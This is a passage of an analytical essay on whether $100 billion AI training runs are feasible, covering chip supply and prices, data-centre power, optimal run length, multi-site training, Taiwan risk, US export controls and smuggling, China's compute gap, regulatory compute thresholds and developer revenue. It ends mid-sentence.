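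The shortage has also kept old chips expensive. Patel calculates that if companies could buy unlimited new chips, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI developers have agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two to three years. Better models also produce more valuable output on the same chip, which helps keep rental prices high. In a shortage, chips lose value more slowly than the formula for amortised cost assumes, so a run costs less than the formula predicts for a developer that owns its chips and more for one that rents them.

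### Why runs can't outgrow the chip supply for long

The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, while compute in the largest training runs is growing 5-fold. The slower rate roughly matches the growth in spending and the fall in prices. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and computing power per dollar is growing 1.49-fold a year, which together give about 2.5-fold growth. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by July.

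Training runs could grow faster than the chip supply because each one used a tiny part of it. Astra's run used 250,000 H100-equivalents, a little under 1% of the roughly 30 million in operation when OpenAI released the model. If runs of similar length kept growing 5-fold a year and the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the stock would double every year. It would reach about 13% in 2030 and 50% in 2032, and in 2033 the run would need more chips than would exist.

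A single company would run short of chips earlier. OpenAI had 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. A developer that had a quarter of the world's chips and put half of them into one run would be using 12.5% of the total, a limit it would reach around 2030. To go further, it would have to divert chips from serving customers and running experiments, or get them from competitors.

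Epoch AI makes a similar calculation for whole companies. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For the industry to grow 4-fold a year when chips improve 1.49-fold, spending has to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world economy.

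If price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, $100 billion would rent about 56 million H100-equivalents for six months in 2030. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, companies would have bought about 1.2 billion H100-equivalents by the middle of 2030, and the run would use about 5% of them. That growth would require yearly chip spending to reach about eight times its 2026 level. If spending stayed flat and only price-performance improved, companies would have bought about 330 million, and the run would need 17% of them, a larger share than OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2025.

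## Data centres, electricity and the length of a run

Besides chips, a developer needs buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. A $100 billion cluster needs about 3 gigawatts, and the largest site now under construction comes close to that. If the $100 billion is instead the rent for a six-month run, the chips need 15 to 20 gigawatts, about as much as the 99 AI data centres that Epoch AI tracks have combined. A run of that size would have to spread over many sites.

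### What a site has to provide

An H100 draws 700 watts, but Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that its share of the server, network and cooling brings the total to about 1,700 watts. Figures for data centres usually give IT power, the capacity needed for the computing equipment alone. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and need 20.4 gigawatts in total, 1.3 times as much.

Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat. One rack of current servers draws 120 to 140 kilowatts, according to Patel, and a next-generation rack will draw almost a megawatt. At Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, xAI had installed 121 large chillers by September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of servers. The electricity supply also has to be steady. The chips in a run work in step, so an outage in one building can stop all the others until the run resumes from a saved copy of the model.

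The chips cost more than the data centres and power plants that support them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* estimates that a 10-gigawatt cluster would cost about $150 billion for 51,000 racks of Nvidia chips and $90 billion for the data centres to house them. A large gas power plant adds only about $1.5 billion per gigawatt. Patel thinks buyers can afford more than twice that, because doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 only from about $1.40 an hour to $1.50.

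Epoch AI (2025) found that gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives the dates for one of the fastest. Builders began clearing land next to an existing building in February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts of IT power by October, 490 by April 2026 and 946 by June. It passed a gigawatt by late November, 21 months after the start.

### Converting $100 billion into gigawatts

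Epoch AI's current estimates put the full cost of a site at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. For a cluster that costs $100 billion, this gives

$100 billion ÷ $38 billion per gigawatt ≈ 2.6 gigawatts

or about 3.4 gigawatts with cooling. At a rent of $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt-year, $100 billion over six months pays for 15 to 20 gigawatts, or 20 to 26 with cooling. Somebody would have to spend roughly $600 billion to $760 billion to build that much.

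The figure of $38 billion per gigawatt is uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, cost $31.2 billion for 824 megawatts, and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, cost $39.3 billion for 1,037 megawatts. Both work out at $37.9 billion per gigawatt even though the companies use different chips, evidently because Epoch AI multiplies each site's power by a standard price. The agreement between the sites therefore doesn't confirm that price. Newer chips also cost more per gigawatt, so a $100 billion cluster of Rubin chips would have only about 2 gigawatts of IT power.

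### The largest sites in late 2026

The table combines Epoch AI's latest figures with the planned sizes from its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Where Epoch AI's pages give no cost for a site at its planned size, the table uses $38 billion per gigawatt.

| Site | IT power now | Cost so far | Planned IT power | Planned cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.25 GW | $47 billion | 1.53 GW | $58 billion | 2027 |
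| New Carlisle | 1.04 GW | $39 billion | 1.93 GW | $73 billion | 2028 |
| Stargate Abilene | 0.82 GW | $31 billion | 0.82 GW | $31 billion | complete |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.37 GW (July) | $14 billion | 2.26 GW | $86 billion | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | under construction | – | 1.75 GW | $67 billion | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | under construction | – | 1.63 GW | $62 billion | 2028 |

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will therefore be close to a $100 billion cluster. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* expects it to reach full size in the second quarter of 2028, with about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's earlier *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 gigawatts of total power by late 2027, so the date may have slipped. But that paper called its figures for this site more speculative than most, so the change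 may only reflect better information. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which is not precise enough to be sure whether Colossus 2 or New Carlisle is larger today.

The record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI found separately that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The difference implies that each watt does about 1.4 times as much computation every year, which agrees with measured gains in chip efficiency.

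If the ten-month doubling continued, a site would reach 2.6 gigawatts in autumn 2027. None of the planned sites in the table reaches that capacity by the end of 2028. But Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has started, and some sites for 2028 may not be under construction yet.

A site with $100 billion of hardware also won't necessarily use all of it for one run. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Owners can also split a site among many smaller jobs. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

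### Getting the electricity

A data centre that takes two years to build can wait much longer for a grid connection. In the United States, requests for more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. New transmission lines take about ten years and new transformers up to two. Utilities also hesitate to build for a single very large customer, because an AI company's bankruptcy could leave them with power lines and plants that nobody needed.

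Many developers therefore generate their own power, at least at first. For Colossus 2, xAI placed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) later reported that the largest proposals from the first half of 2026 relied entirely on off-grid power, though many proposals never get built.

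Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that power plants normally use, and some parts have waiting lists past 2030. Patel expects buyers to get round the shortage with less efficient machines. They can convert aircraft engines, run ship engines on land (as the cloud company Nebius is doing for a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey), or install fuel cells or solar panels with batteries. He counts 16 suppliers of gas-powered equipment with orders for hundreds of gigawatts, and expects about half of the capacity added near the end of the decade to bypass the grid. Buyers can cancel, so the orders are better evidence of demand than of future supply.

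The existing grid also has spare capacity, because utilities build it for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Norris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That is three to four times what a $100 billion rental run would need, but it is spread across the country, and Patel says making the necessary regulatory changes will not be easy.

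Skilled labour could be harder to find. The 1.2-gigawatt project in Abilene had about 5,000 workers on site. At that ratio, building 20 gigawatts at once would take more than 80,000 workers, and the country has around 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint" and expects companies to assemble more of each data centre in Asian factories and ship it in large blocks.

Past forecasts underestimated how fast the power supply for AI data centres could grow. In 2024, Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs before chips did, and its central estimate was that American AI data centres could get about 30 gigawatts by 2030. The world's AI data centres reached about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, and Patel expects the United States to add 20 more gigawatts in 2026. Power shortages have delayed some sites but haven't slowed overall growth much. That may change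 as companies use up the easiest locations.

### Why a run cannot simply last longer

A cluster that trained for nine times as long could do nine times as much arithmetic without using more chips or power at once. Epoch AI found that the training time of the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, GPT-4 reportedly trained for 90 to 100 days and Grok 3 for perhaps 120.

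But a long run commits the developer to the chips and algorithms available when it starts. A rival with the same budget can wait, buy better chips, use better algorithms, and finish on the same day with a better model. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at an instantaneous rate g, and the run lasts L years. For a fixed finishing date,

effective compute ∝ L × e^(−gL)

The first factor is the time spent training and the second is the penalty for starting early. The product is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central figures are a 3-fold improvement a year in algorithms and 1.35-fold in price-performance, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

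| Length of run | Effective compute, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% |
| 4 months | 80% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 18 months | 70% |
| 24 months | 46% |

Extending a run from four months to 8.6 more than doubles the arithmetic but raises effective compute by only about a quarter. This helps explain why developers stop well short of the limit, especially when a shorter run also lets them release a model sooner. Astra's run probably took about four months.

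The limit depends on the rate of progress, and Epoch AI's interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months. If algorithms improve only 2.1-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the best length is 11.5 months. The calculation also assumes that developers can't upgrade during a run, though Epoch AI thinks they could add newly bought chips partway through with some engineering work.

Epoch AI projected that training runs would reach the limit on their length around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If runs stopped lengthening, removing that third on a logarithmic scale would slow growth from 5-fold a year to 5^(2/3), or 2.9-fold. Dividing 5 by the measured 1.4-fold annual lengthening gives a smaller slowdown, to 3.6-fold. After four years, the largest run would be 625 times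 today's size at 5-fold growth, about 170 times at 3.6-fold and 73 times at 2.9-fold.

Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then need larger sites and more power.

### The forecast for 2030

EPRI forecasts that the largest training run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, cooling included. It divides the growth in compute by the two trends that save power:

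growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

Training compute grew about 4-fold a year. Power should have grown only 2.3-fold a year, because each year runs became 1.26 times longer and chips did 1.4 times as much computation per watt. EPRI measured power growth of 2.2-fold a year.

EPRI assumes that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year to 2030 and that efficiency will improve by 33% to 52% a year. The lower figure is the average of two historical trends, 26% for a broad set of chips and 40% for the leading ones. The higher figure adds a one-time doubling, spread over five years, from a switch to 8-bit numbers. EPRI expects runs to lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. Drawing values at random from these ranges gives a central estimate of 2.6-fold yearly growth in power, with 80% of the results between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. Starting from about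 100 megawatts in early 2025, power would reach 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028 and 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030.

The forecast assumes that when runs stop getting longer, developers will build bigger clusters to keep compute growing at the old rate. EPRI acknowledges that they might accept slower growth instead, and so far they seem to have done so. Colossus 2's first 110,000 Blackwell chips had 239 megawatts of IT power, or 2.2 kilowatts each, more than the 1.7 kilowatts that Dean allows. At 2.2 kilowatts of IT power per chip, Astra's 100,000 chips needed about 0.28 gigawatts including cooling, less than the 0.35 to 0.6 gigawatts that the forecast's growth rates give for September 2026.

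A projection from Astra gives a lower range of 2.5 to 5 gigawatts for the largest run in mid-2030. It assumes compute growing 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, as Edelman expected, efficiency improving 1.4-fold and no change in run length. The cluster would cost roughly $75 billion to $150 billion at today's cost per gigawatt, and six months' rent would be $10 billion to $25 billion. EPRI's range implies a cluster cost of $120 billion to $470 billion and six months' rent of $15 billion to $80 billion. A $100 billion cluster is therefore plausible by 2030 even if compute grows more slowly, but $100 billion of rent is above the top of EPRI's range.

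Other estimates fall within that range. Epoch AI calculated 6 gigawatts in 2024 by a similar method. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined clusters rather than training runs. In its dataset of 500 clusters, the power of the leading systems had doubled every year. If past trends continued, the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. Researchers from Epoch AI worked on all of these estimates and used overlapping data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. EPRI does not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power. Epoch AI did in 2024, and estimated that by 2030 the best-placed American company could secure about 8 gigawatts (range 2 to 45) for a run spread over several sites, or 1 to 5 gigawatts at a single campus.

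### Training across several sites

A run drawing 15 to 20 gigawatts would need seven to nine sites as large as Fairwater Wisconsin will be in 2028. To test whether this could work, Epoch AI planned a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Optical fibre totalling 4,800 kilometres would connect the sites.

Each site would train its own copy of the model and exchange corrections with the others after every step, as groups of chips within one data centre already do. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, so at two bytes per parameter each exchange involves 144 terabytes. In a 100-day run with 1.1 billion tokens per step, a step takes about 4.8 seconds.

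Epoch AI set out to keep each exchange under a quarter of a second, so that the exchanges would add at most 5% to the length of the run. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending the data takes most of the remaining time and requires connections of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. The whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

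The 5% figure depends on processing a very large amount of text in each step. Beyond a certain size, larger steps stop helping the model learn, and Epoch AI extrapolated its step size of 1.1 billion tokens from published experiments at smaller scale. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million tokens per step. At that size, the run would need about 32 million exchanges, which could add 80 days if the chips sat idle during each one. Companies could buy more bandwidth to shorten the exchanges, or overlap them with computation, but the slowdown would probably still exceed 5%.

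Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than pretraining, because chips at different sites can generate attempts at tasks separately, without combining corrections every few seconds. Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as the hardest case.

Nobody has publicly shown a training run that spans dozens of distant sites or draws several gigawatts, though companies have split much smaller runs between data centres. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and has reportedly linked training clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. In May 2025, Nvidia tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Projects that train over the ordinary internet use far smaller models, because a typical business connection could exchange the corrections for only about 560 million parameters per second.

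Epoch AI expects companies to keep building the largest single sites they can, because a distributed run has more connections that can fail and needs permits from more authorities. Above about 10 gigawatts, it thinks they will spread training across sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Microsoft is already planning for distributed training, with a network to link its large AI data centres in different regions.

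## Dependence on a few suppliers and countries

A company can spread a training run over many sites, but the chips at all of them come from the same few suppliers. ASML supplies the EUV machines needed to make the chips, TSMC's factories in Taiwan make most of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

A developer that lost its supplier could still do a training run of today's size, because GPT-6 Astra used less than 1% of the AI chips in operation and the developer could rent that many from someone else. A six-month run costing $100 billion in rent would take at least a fifth of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2026. Nobody has that many to spare, so the developer would depend on TSMC and the memory makers to deliver on time for years. It couldn't quickly move its orders elsewhere. Stratechery points out that getting a chip to work on a new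 manufacturing process takes years, which is one reason chip designers have stayed with TSMC through the shortage instead of turning to Samsung or Intel.

### If production in Taiwan stopped

China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. TSMC makes only a portion of its chips in Arizona, and Stratechery noted in January 2026 that those chips had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. The Arizona plant therefore could not replace production in Taiwan on its own.

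If all chip production in Taiwan stopped at the end of 2026, the supply of new AI chips, now about 8 million H100-equivalents a quarter, would soon fall to almost nothing. South Korean factories could still make memory, but there would be few new processors to attach it to. Companies could go on training models and serving customers with the chips they had already bought, about 50 million H100-equivalents.

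The largest training run could keep growing for a while, because it uses so few of the world's chips. Astra's run used about 250,000 H100-equivalents. A company that owned a quarter of the world's 50 million H100-equivalents and used half of them for one run would have 6.25 million, 25 times as many as Astra's run. At 5-fold growth a year, runs would reach that size in two years, around September 2028. A company with OpenAI's share, 10% to 15%, would reach the point of using half its chips for one run after about a year and a half.

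After that, a developer could get more compute only by training for longer, serving fewer customers or taking over a rival's chips. If the 5-fold trend continued to September 2030, the largest run would need 156 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as would exist. A forecast assuming 5-fold growth would then be at least 25 times too high.

If a crisis in Taiwan caused a chip shortage, a forecast that a training run will cost $100 billion could still come true because compute would be more expensive. Using 6.25 million H100-equivalents for four months takes about 18 billion chip-hours, which would cost $37 billion at $2 an hour. If the shortage pushed the price to $5.50, the same run would cost $100 billion, without any of the extra compute that people usually expect for the money.

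A three-month halt would reduce the industry's output by about 8 million H100-equivalents. This would delay many data centres but hardly affect the size of the largest run. Replacing permanently damaged fabs would take years. A new fab takes two to three years to build in normal conditions, with TSMC's engineers and suppliers available, and many of those engineers live in Taiwan. Chipmakers would also need new EUV machines. If 150 of the 250 to 300 now in use were lost, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years. Three to five years is a reasonable guess for a partial recovery, though the industry has never lost so much capacity at once.

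### US export controls in December 2026

If capability depends mainly on compute, a government that controls the supply of chips can limit what its rivals build. People can copy algorithms and finished models, but a $100 billion cluster needs about 2 million H100-equivalents and 3 gigawatts of power. The few companies that can make the chips and the tools to make them are all in the United States or friendly countries.

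The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, added to the rules several times from December 2024 to early 2025, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025).

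The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its rules for selling China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000. The main example is Nvidia's H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. Blackwell chips, which are about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, are well above the limit. Officials used to refuse nearly all applications to sell chips like the H200 to China, and now they decide case by case. Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter has to show that American customers will not have to wait longer, and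 an independent American laboratory has to test the chips. Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of that product to American customers.

BIS tightened the rules again on November 19, 2026, this time for chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It had held since 2009 that providing computing over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia it was not allowed to buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

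That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 35% utilisation, they would take two and a half years to train GPT-4 and more than a century to train Astra. The limit applies to linked data centres as a group, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies there. It also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster says that BIS's new claims about the legality of some earlier rental arrangements are contestable.

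China cannot buy EUV machines, but it can still buy some of ASML's older immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light. The MATCH Act, now before Congress, would ban those sales too. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the restrictions on Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass both by the end of the year.

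### What is known about smuggling

On December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips were being smuggled to China. He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the law.

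Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Nvidia certified it as a cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean entity took ownership of it and three weeks after the United States banned chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on AI chips. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

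This history is suspicious, but it does not prove smuggling. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that senators also raised reports of Chinese developers remotely using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Remote use does not require smuggling, and the export rules did not generally forbid such use until November.

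McGuire thinks the most important question was how many chips had reached China or Chinese shell companies, and Huang gave no number. A B300, the current top Blackwell chip, costs about $40,000, so $4 billion would buy 100,000 of them, the number of chips used to train Astra. Smuggling "billions of dollars" of chips could therefore supply a training run of today's size, if one developer got them all. A $100 billion cluster would need more than $30 billion of smuggled chips, which would be far harder to overlook.

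The evidence about components is firmer. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, the Chinese company Huawei's leading chip in 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 (510,000 of 1.5 million) use foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year.

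### How far behind China is

Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is much slower. Its best model, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than two years to make enough chips for a $100 billion cluster, and at least eleven years to make enough for a six-month training run that spends $100 billion on renting chips.

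Memory supply is currently the main limit on Huawei's AI chip output. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), that output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. China's memory production is growing quickly, and Epoch AI expects the slower speed of Huawei's chips to account for more of the gap with Nvidia by 2028.

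China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy EUV machines, so Epoch AI expects it to stay at the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade. Huawei hopes to get around this limit with LogicFolding, a method of stacking layers of circuits. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) puts Huawei about five years behind TSMC and reports that it plans to make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. The first Ascend chip to use LogicFolding is due in 2030.

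Satellite images show the same gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They identified the cooling units on each building, estimated how much heat the units could rem, and used that to estimate how much power the servers could use. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower suggested that the buildings were in operation. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

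The Horinger site in China has an estimated capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), which was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity at the time of the estimate. Colossus 2 has since grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, lowering the share to about 5%. At 35% utilisation, Horinger would take about 13 months to train a model like Astra. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger's capacity.

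China has plenty of buildings and electricity compared with its supply of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. China's capacity is therefore over 40% of America's, while its main chip designer's output is 4% of Nvidia's.

The 4% figure understates how much compute Chinese developers can use, because it leaves out Huawei's Chinese competitors and the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought, rented or smuggled. Nobody has a reliable total, and published estimates differ 15-fold even for China's data-centre capacity.

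### Do the controls slow China down?

The case for the controls starts from China's main weaknesses. Huawei lacks advanced lithography and HBM, and the United States restricts both. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans and finds that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei can't meet demand at home and has put off selling its AI chips abroad, Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

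Critics reply that the controls gave China a reason to build its own industry. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened, and that the chip shortage probably encouraged Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Some Chinese companies have begun training models on domestic chips, which Chinese developers had little reason to choose before the controls. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for these chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them.

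Both sides can be right because they are talking about different periods. The controls have probably left Chinese developers with less compute this decade, but they have also given Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Whether that helps China in the long run depends mostly on its progress in lithography after 2030. Hugging Face's evidence is a correlation, and the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry well before the controls began in 2022. More efficient algorithms also give China only a limited advantage, since developers such as DeepSeek publish their methods and American companies can use them on far more chips.

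Stratechery objects to the chip controls on different grounds. If only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it a decisive military advantage, China's best response might be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles instead of an invasion. Stratechery therefore argues that China should depend on Nvidia's chips and TSMC's factories, and that only the sale of chip-making tools should be banned. By contrast, Dario Amodei of Anthropic has compared selling H200s to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

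The disagreement is about how much compute matters. If a large lead in compute would give one country a decisive advantage, selling chips to China gives some of that advantage away, but withholding them gives China more reason to attack Taiwan. Both risks are smaller if efficient algorithms can make up for most of the gap. The January 2026 rule on H200s is a compromise that lets China buy some older chips but not the newest ones.

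### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for serious risks and report serious incidents, among other duties. California's SB 53, an AI safety law signed in September 2025, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

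A training compute threshold is useful because a developer can calculate a model's compute before the run starts, while its abilities become clear only when people test the finished model. The threshold also spares small companies and universities, which cannot afford runs large enough to reach it.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not rule out another 22. Renting H100s for a 10²⁵ FLOP training run costs about $16 million today. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49-fold a year, it will cost about $3 million in 2030.

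Better algorithms let capable models stay below regulators' compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4o with a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o took 3.8×10²⁵. If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3-fold a year, a model as good as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 takes less than 4×10²³ in 2026. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many more harmless models. A threshold on training compute also doesn't account for the ability a model gains from using more compute when it answers.

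Outsiders can't easily check what developers report, either. When a company publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI's list put GPT-4.5 at 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP, below California's threshold, but the later estimates are well above it.

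Regulators could get better figures by requiring developers to record which chips they used and for how long, and checking those records against chip sales and electricity use. This would work best for the largest runs, because a run that needs several gigawatts leaves evidence at power companies, chipmakers and construction sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 3,000 H100s for four months, few enough to go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre.

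## Whether revenue and investors can pay for such runs

To recover the cost of a $100 billion run within a year, a developer would need about $167 billion of revenue at a 60% gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve customers. That is about two and a half times Anthropic's current yearly revenue rate. Investors have so far been willing to pay for growth before the revenue arrives.

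### How one model pays for the next

Forecasts of ever-larger runs depend on each model helping to finance the next. Customers pay to use a model, and that revenue, along with the hope of more, persuades investors to fund a larger run. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness (2024) that every tenfold increase in AI investment had so far brought in enough revenue to justify it.

According to Dylan Patel's figures, quoted in Tunguz's *Revenue per megawatt*, a megawatt of computing costs $10 million to $15 million, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from one. At best, then, $10 spent on serving customers brings in $50, and the company can spend the difference on training. As recently as 2024, Anthropic spent $1.94 on compute for every dollar of revenue.

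Even a developer with good margins can run short of money if it grows fast enough. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* gives the example of a company with a 50% gross margin. If its computing fleet stays the same size, half its chips can serve customers and earn enough to pay for the other half, which do research and train the next model. But if the company needs three times as much compute next year, and wants to spend as much on research this year as it will on serving customers next year, research alone would take 1.5 times all the compute it has now. Investors have to cover the gap, and they will only do so while they expect the growth to continue.

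Such confidence in OpenAI has weakened before. Patel says that for about four months, suppliers refused to sign new deals with the company because they thought it couldn't pay. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building data centres for OpenAI, fell sharply. After OpenAI raised $110 billion, the same suppliers were eager to sign.

The loop can also break because developers have to order compute long before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said that small changes in weekly or monthly growth lead to "very, very different outcomes", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (2026). A company growing 10% a month is 9.8 times as large after two years, while one growing 8% a month is 6.3 times as large. If a company orders compute for 10% growth but grows 8%, it has no customers for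 more than a third of its capacity.

### What a $100 billion run has to earn

The break-even revenue is

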